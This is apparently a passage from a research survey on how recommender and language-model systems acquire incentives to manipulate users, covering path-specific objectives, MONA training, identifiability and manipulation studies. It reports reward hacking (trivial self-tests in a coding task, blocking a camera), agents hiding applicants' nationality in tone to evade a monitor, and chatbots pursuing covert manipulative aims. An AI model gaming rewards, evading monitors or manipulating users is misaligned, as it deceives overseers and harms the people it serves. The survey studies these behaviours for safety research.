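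The two-step feed shows a problem with comparing averages. Varied taste counts as 0 and narrow taste as 1, and the baseline is to show the balanced item first. If the feed shows the hook first to a randomly chosen share p of users, the average taste at the second step is p, so the influence is p. Expected clicks are 1.2 + 0.1p. With a budget of 0.3, the feed gets the most expected clicks by completely narrowing the taste of three users in ten. The budget limits the average damage but doesn't protect any particular person. If the averages cover a whole population, a recommender could move half its users to the left and half to the right without using any of its budget.

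### A reason to steer people back

A penalty on preference change has to outweigh what the agent gains from manipulation. In the two-step feed, suppose the designer subtracts λ from the agent's return if the user's taste at the second step differs from the baseline of varied taste. Showing the hook first then yields 1.3 − λ, so any λ above 0.1 is enough to prevent it. If a narrow user always clicked the hook, λ would have to be above 0.2. The path-specific scores of 1.2 and 1.0, by contrast, don't depend on the gain from manipulation.

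Suppose a user's taste narrows for reasons unrelated to the feed, while the baseline taste is still varied. The feed also has a sampler, an item that a narrow user clicks with probability 0.7 and that makes their taste varied again. If the feed shows the hook twice, it gets 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 expected clicks and incurs the penalty λ. If it shows the sampler and then the balanced item, it gets 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 expected clicks and no penalty. When λ exceeds 0.5, the feed therefore scores higher by changing the user's taste back to varied.

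A path-specific feed has no reason to influence the user's taste, because its calculation uses the same designer-chosen taste for the second step whichever item it shows first. The second step therefore adds the same amount to both items, and the hook beats the sampler by 0.9 to 0.7 on the first click. A penalty on preference change, by contrast, adds a reward node to the causal influence diagram, with an arrow running into it from the user's taste. This creates a path from the feed's action through the taste to a reward, so by the graphical test the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive, which now favours the baseline taste.

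Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the problem, warning that a system that blindly minimised the distance from initial preferences would try to keep people as they were. Their objective is a milder case, but it creates the same incentive. It uses the user's initial preferences to value the item, but the real user picks it. A recommender can therefore raise its score by keeping the real user's preferences close to the initial ones, so that the user keeps picking what their earlier self would have liked. A path-specific objective uses the inserted preferences both to value the item and to simulate the pick.

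Steering people back isn't always wrong, and a penalty can prevent harm that a path-specific objective allows. A path-specific feed shows the popular clip from the earlier example, which gets many immediate clicks and narrows taste as a side effect. Under the penalty, the clip scores 0.7 + 0.9 − λ = 1.6 − λ, so a λ above 0.4 makes the feed choose the balanced item instead. With these invented numbers, setting λ between 0.4 and 0.5 would avoid both the clip and the sampler, but a real designer would not know where that range lies or whether it exists.

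### Systems that do not look ahead

Shortening the planning horizon removes the incentive to influence users without requiring a model of their preferences. In the two-step feed, a system that counts only the present click shows the balanced item first, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. The second click no longer counts as a reward, so no path leads from the first item through the user's taste to a reward. Recommenders have traditionally worked this way.

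Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest the more limited change of keeping reinforcement learning out of the part of a recommender that represents the user. Whether this helps depends on the rest of the system. If another part still chooses items to maximise clicks over a whole session, the path from item to taste to later clicks remains, and an accurate model of the user might even make that path easier to exploit.

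A one-step system also gives up useful planning. Suppose a feed can use one slot to show a question about which languages the user reads. The question earns no click, so the feed forgoes the 0.6 expected clicks from the balanced item. If the answer raises the probability of a click from 0.6 to 0.7 on each of the next ten items, the feed gains 1.0 expected clicks. A one-step feed will never show the question because it ignores those later clicks, but a path-specific feed with a long enough horizon will, since the gain comes from information about the user and not from a change in the user's taste.

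### What a longer or shorter horizon changes

Researchers have disagreed about whether short planning horizons are safer. Carroll and colleagues study dynamic-reward decision processes, in which the system can change the person's standard of evaluation. They trace the disagreement to three different effects of the horizon.

Shortening the planning horizon limits what the system can learn to do. If a form of influence takes ten steps, a system trained with a horizon of five cannot learn it. This rules out slow manipulation, but also teaching someone a difficult idea.

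The horizon also determines whether influence pays for itself. In an earlier version of the two-step feed, a narrow user clicked the hook with probability 0.7, and the feed did better to leave the user alone. With more steps, that changes:

| Number of steps | Balanced item throughout | Hook throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.7 |

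Narrowing the user's preferences loses the feed 0.2 clicks once and gains it 0.1 at every later step, so the feed is ahead from the fourth step on. Discounting can prevent this by shrinking the later gains. If the steps continue forever, narrowing raises the discounted total of clicks only when the discount factor γ is above two thirds.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for deterministic cases with two possible standards of evaluation, where the system can move the person from the first to the second but not back. Suppose the highest long-run average reward per step is greater after the change than without it. Then, for any sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximises the person's ratings as they give them will bring about the change. Even a tiny difference in averages is enough, because making the change loses a fixed amount of reward once, while the gains keep adding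 up. The theorem gives no minimum length for the horizon, and a designer's fixed horizon may be much too short for the result to apply.

The third effect favours long horizons. Some influence gains clicks at once but loses them later, and a one-step system ignores the later loss. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but leaves people disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose the feed has a clickbait item that a new user clicks with probability 0.8, after which they click anything with probability only 0.2. A one-step feed shows the clickbait, because 0.8 is more than the balanced item's 0.6. A two-step feed avoids it, because its expected total of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 clicks is less than the balanced item's 1.2. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

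A path-specific objective can produce the same error as the one-step feed. If the designer marks the user's trust as delicate, the calculation treats trust as intact whatever the feed shows, and the clickbait scores 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. The designer would have to class trust as robust for the calculation to count its loss.

Carroll and colleagues define incentives for influence broadly enough to include the one-step feed's preference for clickbait. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to avoid all such incentives, and add that it is often hard to tell whether a system really is short-sighted. A feed that chose each item by its predicted effect on next month's visits would nominally have a one-step horizon, but it would still be optimising for a later outcome.

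### One-step training with an overseer who looks ahead

Some tasks need foresight, which a person can supply in place of the training process. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) develop this idea for language-model agents in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They target *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high reward for behaviour its designers would not want. They call it multi-step if it requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. The hook followed by a click from a narrowed user is an example.

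At step i, instead of adding up present and later rewards, a MONA agent maximises

r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)

where s_i is the state and a_i the action. The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves prospects for later steps. The overseer gives it without observing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer in advance.

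The theorem about incentives uses the graphical test again. In an ordinary agent's diagram, a path runs from the present action through every later state to a later reward, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive over all of those states. A MONA agent doesn't maximise later rewards, so in its diagram the paths to reward run only through the state the action immediately affects, and they end at the immediate reward and the approval. The diagram therefore admits incentives over those three nodes but not over later states or rewards. A recommender trained this way would have no incentive to change a user's preferences to get more clicks later.

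In the two-step feed, the result depends on what the overseer approves of. Suppose the overseer doesn't know that the hook narrows taste and expects 0.6 clicks at the second step whichever item comes first. The balanced item then scores 1.2 and the hook 1.0, the same as under the path-specific objective. MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't have to detect the trick to withhold reward for it. But if the overseer knows what the hook does and forecasts later clicks accurately, the hook scores 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, and the feed shows it.

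Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward an optimal policy would go on to earn, a MONA agent is optimal for the original reward. They offer this as evidence that one-step training need not make an agent incompetent. But if the original reward counts clicks, perfect approval also brings back the manipulative feed. Another result is more useful for safety. If approval instead equals the reward an expert's policy would go on to earn, the agent earns at least as much as the expert, so it can do better than imitation.

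The frozen preference model from the previous section is a special case, as Farquhar and colleagues point out. It drops the immediate reward and uses the model's predicted clicks as the approval.

### Tests on coding, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments, none of which involves changing a person's preferences. In two of them, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and each task had two steps. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also reinforced what the agent did in the first.

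In the coding task, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. Another language model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem. The program's reward was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, with a small deduction for length. The prompt told the agent that it was a bad programmer, so that training had room to improve its performance.

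After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten training runs of each kind, the ordinary agents earned higher measured reward, but the MONA agents did better on good tests that neither had seen.

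In the loan task, the agent summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The task was designed so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while cash flow matched that decision in 70 per cent of cases. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

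MONA agents reached about that level. Ordinary agents exceeded it by learning to convey nationality through tone, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. One summary stressed a Welsh applicant's low debts, while the summary for an otherwise identical English applicant stressed how little money she had to spare. When Farquhar and colleagues swapped the nationalities in the applications, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply and the MONA agents' did not.

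The monitor may not have taught the agent to hide what it was doing. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that it favoured mentioning nationality. The agent still conveyed nationality by tone without mentioning it. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began.

The third environment is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole. An ordinary agent blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both into the hole.

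Here Farquhar and colleagues could vary the horizon and the quality of the approval separately. They took the approval from a policy that behaves as intended and added random noise. With accurate approval, the one-step agent pushed in one box and did not block the camera. Longer horizons made blocking more common. With very noisy approval, the agent needed a horizon of several steps to do the task at all, but some settings still gave good performance without blocking. In a separate test, an agent that began by always blocking the camera stopped doing so under MONA, so the method can remove this behaviour as well as prevent an agent from discovering it.

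Results from a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, were inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to produce stable collusion, but the agents began to collude and then went back to competing.

### The incentives over the approver

Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to control the approval itself, because it can earn more by making a harmful action look promising to the person who rates it. Flattery is the simplest case because it takes only one step, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot solve it. The simulated therapist that encouraged a user's addiction earned its rating in a single exchange, so MONA would not have removed that incentive. For the same reason, the designer has to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge each one.

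The incentive also returns if approval depends on results. In a further loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of a model read the agent's summary and make the decision, then used the outcome as approval for the summary. The agent could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model, and nationality affected the decisions again. A recommender whose approval depended on how a simulated user later responded would have a similar weakness, since it could earn approval by changing the simulated user.

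Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of giving approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is for overseers to credit an action only if it would help them finish the task by their own plan, but this restricts the agent to plans the overseers could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that overseers will often do better to predict how useful an action will be without seeing what follows. A prediction market would draw on more information, but traders who noticed the hidden nationality might correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then reward the trick without understanding it. At the other extreme, the overseer plays out the whole task and uses the resulting reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

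Even with well-chosen approval, a MONA agent could still carry out a multi-step hack. The first step might earn a high score for other reasons, and the agent could then exploit it. Earlier training might also have given the agent aims that lead it to hack even when hacking isn't rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues expect accidental hacks to be much rarer than those an agent is trained to find. They also accept a loss of ability, since an agent cannot learn a brilliant plan whose first move looks like a blunder to its overseer. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought it was enough to monitor those systems and fix problems as they arose.

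For a recommender, approval can also bring back the incentive to push users towards preferences that someone has approved. Suppose the overseer thinks varied taste is better and adds 0.5 to the approval score of anything that produces it. If a user's taste has narrowed for the user's own reasons, the sampler's first-step score rises from 0.7 to 1.2, above the hook's 0.9. The feed then changes the user's taste in a single step because the overseer approves of the result.

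## Whether the objective can be computed for real users

For real users, the designer has to estimate a path-specific score from experiments and logs, using a model of how people change and a causal diagram. Even perfect experiments are not always enough to determine the score.

### What a perfect experiment leaves open

A quantity is *identifiable* from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine its value. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) worked out which path-specific effects are identifiable from the results of every possible experiment on the variables in a diagram.

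One example is the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, but headaches do not. Experiments can determine how AZT would affect survival if patients took the same painkillers they would have taken without it, but not how it would affect survival if they took the same antibiotics they would have taken without it.

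Pneumonia causes the problem because it affects survival both directly and by determining who takes antibiotics. The calculation requires knowing whether a patient would get pneumonia with AZT for the direct path, and whether the same patient would get it without AZT for the antibiotic path. We can't observe both, because no patient both takes AZT and goes without it. Headaches don't cause this problem because they affect survival only through painkillers, so the calculation requires only the headaches a patient would have without AZT.

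Avin and colleagues call a variable like the pneumonia a *recanting witness*. It meets three conditions:

- the action affects it along a path that counts;
- it affects the outcome along a path that counts;
- it also affects the outcome along a path that does not count.

Experiments cannot identify the effect if the diagram contains such a variable. Otherwise they can, provided that no hidden cause affects two of the variables at once. The variable is called a "recanting witness" because, as Shpitser's *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) explains, it behaves on one path as though the treatment were active, then "changes the story" and behaves on another as though it were not.

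Farquhar and colleagues restate this theorem with a negation reversed, so that an effect seems unidentifiable when there is no such variable. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states it correctly. Farquhar and colleagues' own conclusion also requires the correct version, because they say their objective is not identifiable beyond one step due to a witness. The witness is the next robust state, S₁. The agent's action affects S₁, which affects later rewards and also affects later preferences along an arrow that their method deletes.

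The original two-step feed has no recanting witness, because the only arrow the calculation deletes starts at the first item. A designer who could measure and set users' taste could find the scores of 1.2 and 1.0 by experiment. If the feed also affects how often people come back, there is a witness.

In one example, a feed starts with either a documentary, which is the default, or a quiz. Users click the documentary with probability 0.6 and the quiz with probability 0.7. Half of the users become frequent visitors, whichever item they see first. Frequent visitors see two more items, while other users see one. Frequent visits narrow a user's taste. The feed matches later items to taste, so a user with narrow taste clicks each one with probability 0.9, and a user with varied taste with probability 0.6. The designer treats visits as robust and taste as delicate.

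To score the quiz, we need to know how often each user would visit after the quiz and what taste the same user would have had after the documentary. Perhaps the same people become frequent visitors after either item. Frequent visitors then have narrow default taste and give 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 later clicks, while the others give 0.6, for an average of 1.2. Or perhaps the documentary brings back one half of the users and the quiz brings back the other half. Frequent visitors after the quiz then have varied default taste and give 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 later clicks, while the others have narrow default taste and give 0.9, for an average of 1.05. With the first click added, the totals are:

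| | Same people return after either item | Different people return after each item |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks in an experiment, documentary | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Clicks in an experiment, quiz | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Path-specific score, documentary | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Path-specific score, quiz | 1.9 | 1.75 |

The feed should show the quiz if the same people return and the documentary if different people do. No experiment can distinguish the two cases, because each user starts with only one of the items. Avin and colleagues prove their theorem with a similar pair of models. The two models give the same results in every experiment, but the path-specific probability of the outcome is 1 in one and 5/6 in the other.

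### Assumptions that fill the gap

The two columns of the table are the extreme cases, so experiments are enough to place the quiz's score between 1.75 and 1.9. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that mild assumptions could sometimes narrow such a range. If we assume here that people who would return after the documentary are at least as likely as others to return after the quiz, the quiz scores at least 1.825 and is the better choice, since the documentary scores 1.8.

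The score is exactly 1.825 if a user's response to one item is independent of their response to the other. Farquhar and colleagues mention this stronger kind of assumption, counterfactual independence, as a way to make the effect identifiable. Medical statisticians make comparable assumptions. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026), for example, sets out conditions for estimating the effect along one path, including the independence of certain variables across counterfactual worlds. Nobody can check such independence directly, and it is implausible for the feed because some people probably visit more than others whatever they see.

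Better records would also help. For example, if age perfectly predicted which users return after each item, experiments within each age group would show which column of the table is correct.

Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception to their theorem. The feed's score is not linear because it multiplies the number of visits by the probability of a click, so it matters which visitors have narrow taste. If frequent visits instead added a fixed number of clicks regardless of taste, the designer would need to know only how many people visit frequently after the quiz and how many have narrow taste after the documentary, and experiments can measure both.

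Another option is to optimise a different quantity. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) describes a diagram with four paths from a treatment to an outcome, two of which share an intermediate variable. Without stronger assumptions, one can determine the combined effect of those two paths from data, but not the separate effect of each. The paper studies "recanting-twin" effects as a substitute. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) proposes a different definition of a path-specific effect, which it claims is identifiable even when paths share a variable in this way. A designer who adopted either substitute would no longer be maximising Farquhar and colleagues' objective, and would need a new proof that the incentive to change users is gone.

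*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) ties path-specific effects to interventions that a trial could in principle carry out. For example, a nicotine patch delivers the nicotine in cigarettes without the smoke. But this approach offers no general solution to the recanting witness problem. For the feed, it would require a way to make people visit often without the visits affecting their taste.

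The crudest baseline freezes every user's taste as varied, so the designer doesn't need to know which taste each user would have had after the documentary. Later clicks then average 0.9 after either item, so the quiz scores 1.6 and the documentary 1.5. In Pearl's terms, this is a controlled effect rather than a natural one, and an experimenter who could set people's taste could measure it. But this baseline favours the quiz in both columns of the table, and the quiz is the wrong choice if different people return after each item.

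The objective can be computed in a simulator because the designer writes the function that determines each simulated user's visits, and can run the same user, with the same random numbers, through both items to get both outcomes. But the result depends on what the designer assumed about users. A simulator in which the same people return after either item and one in which different people return after each would fit every experiment equally well, yet lead to different recommendations.

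### The same calculation for HIV drugs

Medicine has a working example of choosing actions by their effect along one path. Antiretroviral drugs control HIV, but patients often stop taking them as prescribed, partly because the drugs are toxic. A drug may therefore fail because it works badly or because patients don't take it. In *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways*, Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser (2018) looked for the treatment rule with the best chemical effect, assuming that patients took their drugs as reliably as they would take an easier reference drug.

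Let w be a patient's characteristics, f(w) the drug the rule assigns, m the patient's adherence, a′ the reference drug and Y the outcome. With one decision, the expected outcome is the average of Y under the probabilities

Σ_{w,m} P(Y given f(w), m, w) × P(m given a′, w) × P(w)

The first factor describes how patients do with a given drug and a given level of adherence. The second describes how well patients of a given type adhere to the reference drug, and the third describes how common that type is. Researchers can estimate all three from patient records if they have measured the important common causes. There is no recanting witness, because the calculation uses adherence only as it would be under the reference drug.

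Nabi and colleagues allow any number of decision points and illustrate their methods on HIV patients in Nigeria, although Farquhar and colleagues describe this work as limited to a single time step. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) had already given a general algorithm for deciding when such rules are identifiable. The more important difference between the two methods is which arrows they change. Nabi and colleagues use reference values only on arrows that leave a treatment. Every other variable keeps one value throughout the calculation, so none of them can be a recanting witness.

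In the feed example, their method would cut the arrow from the first item to taste but keep the arrow from visits to taste. The effect would stay identifiable, but the item could still affect later clicks through visits and then taste, so by the graphical test the diagram would admit an incentive to change taste by way of visits. Farquhar and colleagues also cut the arrow from visits to taste, which removes the incentive but creates the recanting witness that makes the effect unidentifiable.

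### Measuring a change of mind

Nabi and colleagues' calculation relies on records of adherence. A platform has no comparable record of preferences, but it could ask its users.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, and then gave their final position. The model had a covert goal. In one condition, the researchers told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A control group read information cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards, participants could commit to acting on their view, including with money.

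The conversations changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed by topic and country. A baseline measured among American users discussing finance may therefore be wrong for Indian users discussing health. The frequency of manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how successful the model was, so a designer cannot reliably infer the effect on people by counting these techniques in transcripts.

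A platform can learn how preferences develop under the default feed by showing that feed to a randomly chosen control group and surveying them. This is particularly useful for a path-specific objective because what the platform shows other users cannot affect the answers, unless the two groups influence each other. But the survey gives only an average for all users or for each kind of user. To score one person, the platform would need to know how that person's preferences would have developed under the default feed.

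Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested how well language models can predict changes in individuals' views. They recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain, who each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. In some conditions, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, which could be harmful, such as making a lonely user more dependent on the chatbot, or prosocial, such as supporting the user's wellbeing. The researchers also varied whether GPT-4o had a profile of the user. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a statement related to their question from 0 to 100.

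Four language models then read each conversation, along with the statement and the person's first rating, and predicted the second rating. Their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at between 0.38 and 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Existing detectors of manipulative language did much worse, and most had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved.

The errors were still large. The root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to big mistakes, was 20 to 22 points. The real changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would have worked almost as well. GPT-4o had the lowest average error, at 14.3 points. People's ratings moved by just under 16 points on average, so forecasting no change for anyone would have been almost as accurate. Demographic details and personality scores helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but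 made little difference to the other models.

The errors also had a direction. GPT-4o tended to underestimate how far people would move, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 overestimated it.

A path-specific score needs a harder prediction than this one. The models in the experiment were given the conversation that had changed the person's mind, but computing a baseline means predicting the result of a conversation that never takes place. The prediction also has to extend further into the future, because a recommender that plans over weeks needs a prediction of how preferences develop over that time. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs immediately after the conversation and don't know how long the changes lasted.

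### How faithful simulated people are

A policy baseline requires simulated users who respond to the default policy as real ones would. Researchers have only recently begun to check such simulations against people. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that many studies use simulated users in place of real ones, but few directly compare how the two behave.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests how closely simulated users match real people on a benchmark in which a chatbot handles customer service for an airline and a shop. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the same customers in 165 tasks, then compared them with 31 simulators. They measured agreement with an index that runs from 0 to 100 and combines six measures, including how customers give information,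 react to mistakes and rate the service. Different groups of people scored 92.7 against one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Models trained specifically to imitate people did no better, and one scored 46.9.

The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information at once and showed little real uncertainty. When the chatbot made a mistake, they tried something else instead of objecting as people would have. The chatbot therefore succeeded more often with them than with humans. The simulated customers also rated the service too generously, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings too high by 18 per cent of the scale. More capable language models did not reliably simulate customers more accurately.

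Some of these errors would do little harm in a path-specific calculation. If simulated users click everything 10 per cent too often, every action's score rises by the same proportion and the ranking of actions stays the same. It matters more if simulated users never become frustrated or disillusioned, because the system would then recommend the clickbait item from the earlier example even if the designer had classed trust as robust.

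A user simulator needs to reproduce the variety of real behaviour as well as the average. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports that earlier work found that tests on simulated users estimate an agent's performance poorly and obscure differences between demographic groups. The paper claims to be the first to measure how well simulators reproduce the whole distribution of real behaviour.

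A baseline depends most on correctly predicting how users' preferences would change, and none of this tests that directly. Zhou and colleagues gave each customer a goal, such as booking a flight from New York to Seattle, and the comparison concerns how people pursue that goal. A simulator could reproduce that behavior perfectly and still be wrong about how six months of recommendations would change what someone wants.

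### Where taste ends

The designer has to decide which variables to include before estimating anything. Farquhar and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, because it is unclear how to divide a real setting into the nodes of a diagram. Someone who starts watching baking videos every evening may have come to like baking, or may have learned enough to follow harder recipes. They may be tired after work, or may open the app at nine o'clock without thinking. A log of clicks does not separate taste, knowledge, mood and habit, because all four raise the same click rate.

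The choice of which traits to mark as delicate can reverse the feed's decision. In the two-step example, the hook raises the probability of the second click from 0.6 to 0.9. Suppose much of this increase comes from habit, so that a user with the new habit but the old taste would click with probability 0.85. If the designer marks only taste as delicate, the hook scores 0.4 + 0.85 = 1.25 and beats the balanced item's 1.2. If habit is delicate too, the hook scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 and loses. In the first case, the feed has no incentive to change the user's taste, but it still shows the hook because the new habit makes the second click more likely.

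Dividing the person more finely can also create a recanting witness. If mood is treated as robust and taste as delicate, for example, mood can affect clicks both directly and by changing taste. Treating the whole person as delicate avoids this witness, but the system then gets no credit for improving the person.

Even a single belief is hard to measure. One statement in Shen and colleagues' study was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support, and they acknowledge that participants may have interpreted such statements differently. A rating also doesn't record how the belief changed. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people evidence to weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses their reasoning. Either could move someone's rating from 40 to 60. To exclude manipulation but keep persuasion, a designer would need a variable that lies on only one of the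 two paths.

Computing the objective also requires someone to observe the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent can't calculate its own score if part of that state is hidden from it, although the designer can if they know the hidden part. Designers normally know it in a simulation, but on a real platform they know little more about a user's preferences than the agent does.

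### Wrong numbers and wrong diagrams

Farquhar and colleagues accept that their estimates will sometimes be inaccurate, but argue that all their baselines still remove the path from the action to the delicate state. In the two-step feed, the balanced item scores 0.2 higher than the hook whatever default taste the designer inserts.

This makes the errors in the recent studies less alarming, because a company can remove the incentive to influence users long before it can predict them well. A model that is 20 points wrong about a user's beliefs may recommend unsuitable articles, but as long as the system uses the same estimate of those beliefs to score every action, it cannot raise its score by making the error larger or smaller.

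An error in the diagram is more serious because collecting more data would not correct it. The feed that ignored habit had accurate numbers but still gained from changing the user, because the diagram misclassified habit.

### Deception and language models

Applying the method to a language model requires a diagram of a conversation. A natural choice is to treat the human's belief or decision as delicate, so that the model is not rewarded for misleading people. Sahbane and colleagues did this with simple agents instead of a language model, and took their definition of deception from *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues.

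The definition refers only to behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the statement was false. One agent deceives another about a statement if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the statement, and the deceiver does not believe it. The weak signaller that bluffs its opponent into not attacking meets these conditions.

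In the other game, in which the path-specific agent learned nothing, a signaller sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and sends a message to a second player, who bets on the number. The signaller usually earns its reward when the bet is right. One time in ten, it can earn more if the second player bets on the next number up, so its best policy is to lie in those cases and tell the truth in the rest. Cutting the path from the message to the bet removes the reward for both lying and telling the truth.

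Sahbane and colleagues compared the path-specific objective with *shielding*, which adopts a candidate policy only if it passes a check for deception. The shielded agent learned to report the number truthfully every time. It could do so because the check rejects only deceptive influence, whereas the path-specific objective removed credit for all influence on the bet.

A chat assistant that learns from users' ratings resembles this signaller, because its replies earn good ratings mostly by affecting what people think. But shielding would be hard to apply to such an assistant. It requires checking every possible situation, and this game has only six. It also has to start from a safe policy, and it assumes that the other player's strategy stays fixed.

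Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in the ice cream grid and a simulated recommender, and Sahbane and colleagues tested them in these two games. None of the tests involved a language model or real users, and neither paper reports a deployed system. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), a doctoral thesis by one of the objective's inventors, develops the underlying theory of incentives further, but it describes its approach as conceptual and includes no experiments on AI systems. Computing time probably isn't what limits the method, since the objective added less than 15 per cent to training time in the simulated recommender, though that recommender could read its users' preferences directly from a table.

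## Influence that remains when the incentive is gone

A path-specific objective removes a system's incentive to change its users, but the system may still change them. How much that matters depends on whether the delicate state is stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. They also give an example from computer security, where requiring a programmer to type "Delete my_repo" before erasing a project makes accidental deletion unlikely but doesn't stop an intruder. Path-specific objectives suit states like this because they remove the motive for an attack, though they don't prevent accidents.

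Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and already meet influences from many directions. This hypothesis would be hard to confirm, because however many cases of ordinary behaviour turn out to be harmless, a single harmful one would prove a state unstable. Stability is also always a matter of degree, since any manipulable state can be harmed by some behaviour.

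### When the user's favourite item changes the user

The two-step feed becomes unstable if we change one number. Suppose a user with varied taste clicks the hook with probability 0.7 instead of 0.4. The hook is now this user's favourite, ahead of the balanced item at 0.6, so the fixed rule also picks it for the second step when the user's taste is varied. The default is still to show the balanced item first:

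| First item | Path-specific score | Clicks the feed would really get | Taste after the first item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 | 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 | Varied |
| Hook | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 | Narrow |

The path-specific feed shows the hook first, as an ordinary feed would, and the user's taste narrows. As with the popular clip in the earlier example, the narrowing adds nothing to the score, but the user ends up in the same state as if the feed had been optimised to cause it. Farquhar and colleagues give a more worrying version, in which the content that most interests someone with a certain world-view would also radicalise them.

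In his thesis, Carey defines an *impact incentive* to cover such cases. Let W be a variable, W_π its value under policy π, π′ a baseline policy and δ a measure of distance. An agent has an impact incentive over W if, for some threshold c above zero, every optimal policy π satisfies

E[δ(W_π, W_π′)] > c

In the example, varied taste counts as 0 and narrow taste as 1, and the baseline shows the balanced item first. The only optimal policy under the path-specific objective shows the hook, so the distance is 1. The feed therefore has an impact incentive over taste but no instrumental control incentive.

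Carey also proves that a diagram admits an impact incentive over a variable if and only if the decision has a directed path to that variable and a directed path to a reward. The two paths can be separate, whereas an instrumental control incentive requires a single path from the decision through the variable to the reward. This makes the new graphical test nearly useless for showing that a recommender has no impact incentive over taste. A recommender's choices have to affect the clicks it is rewarded for, so if they affect taste at all, the diagram admits the incentive. A designer has to measure the side effect to learn whether it is large or harmful.

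### Incentives that training hides

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change their own future inputs. A recommender can do this by changing what its users like or who its users are. For example, if some types of user are easier to predict, it can improve its accuracy by driving the others away.

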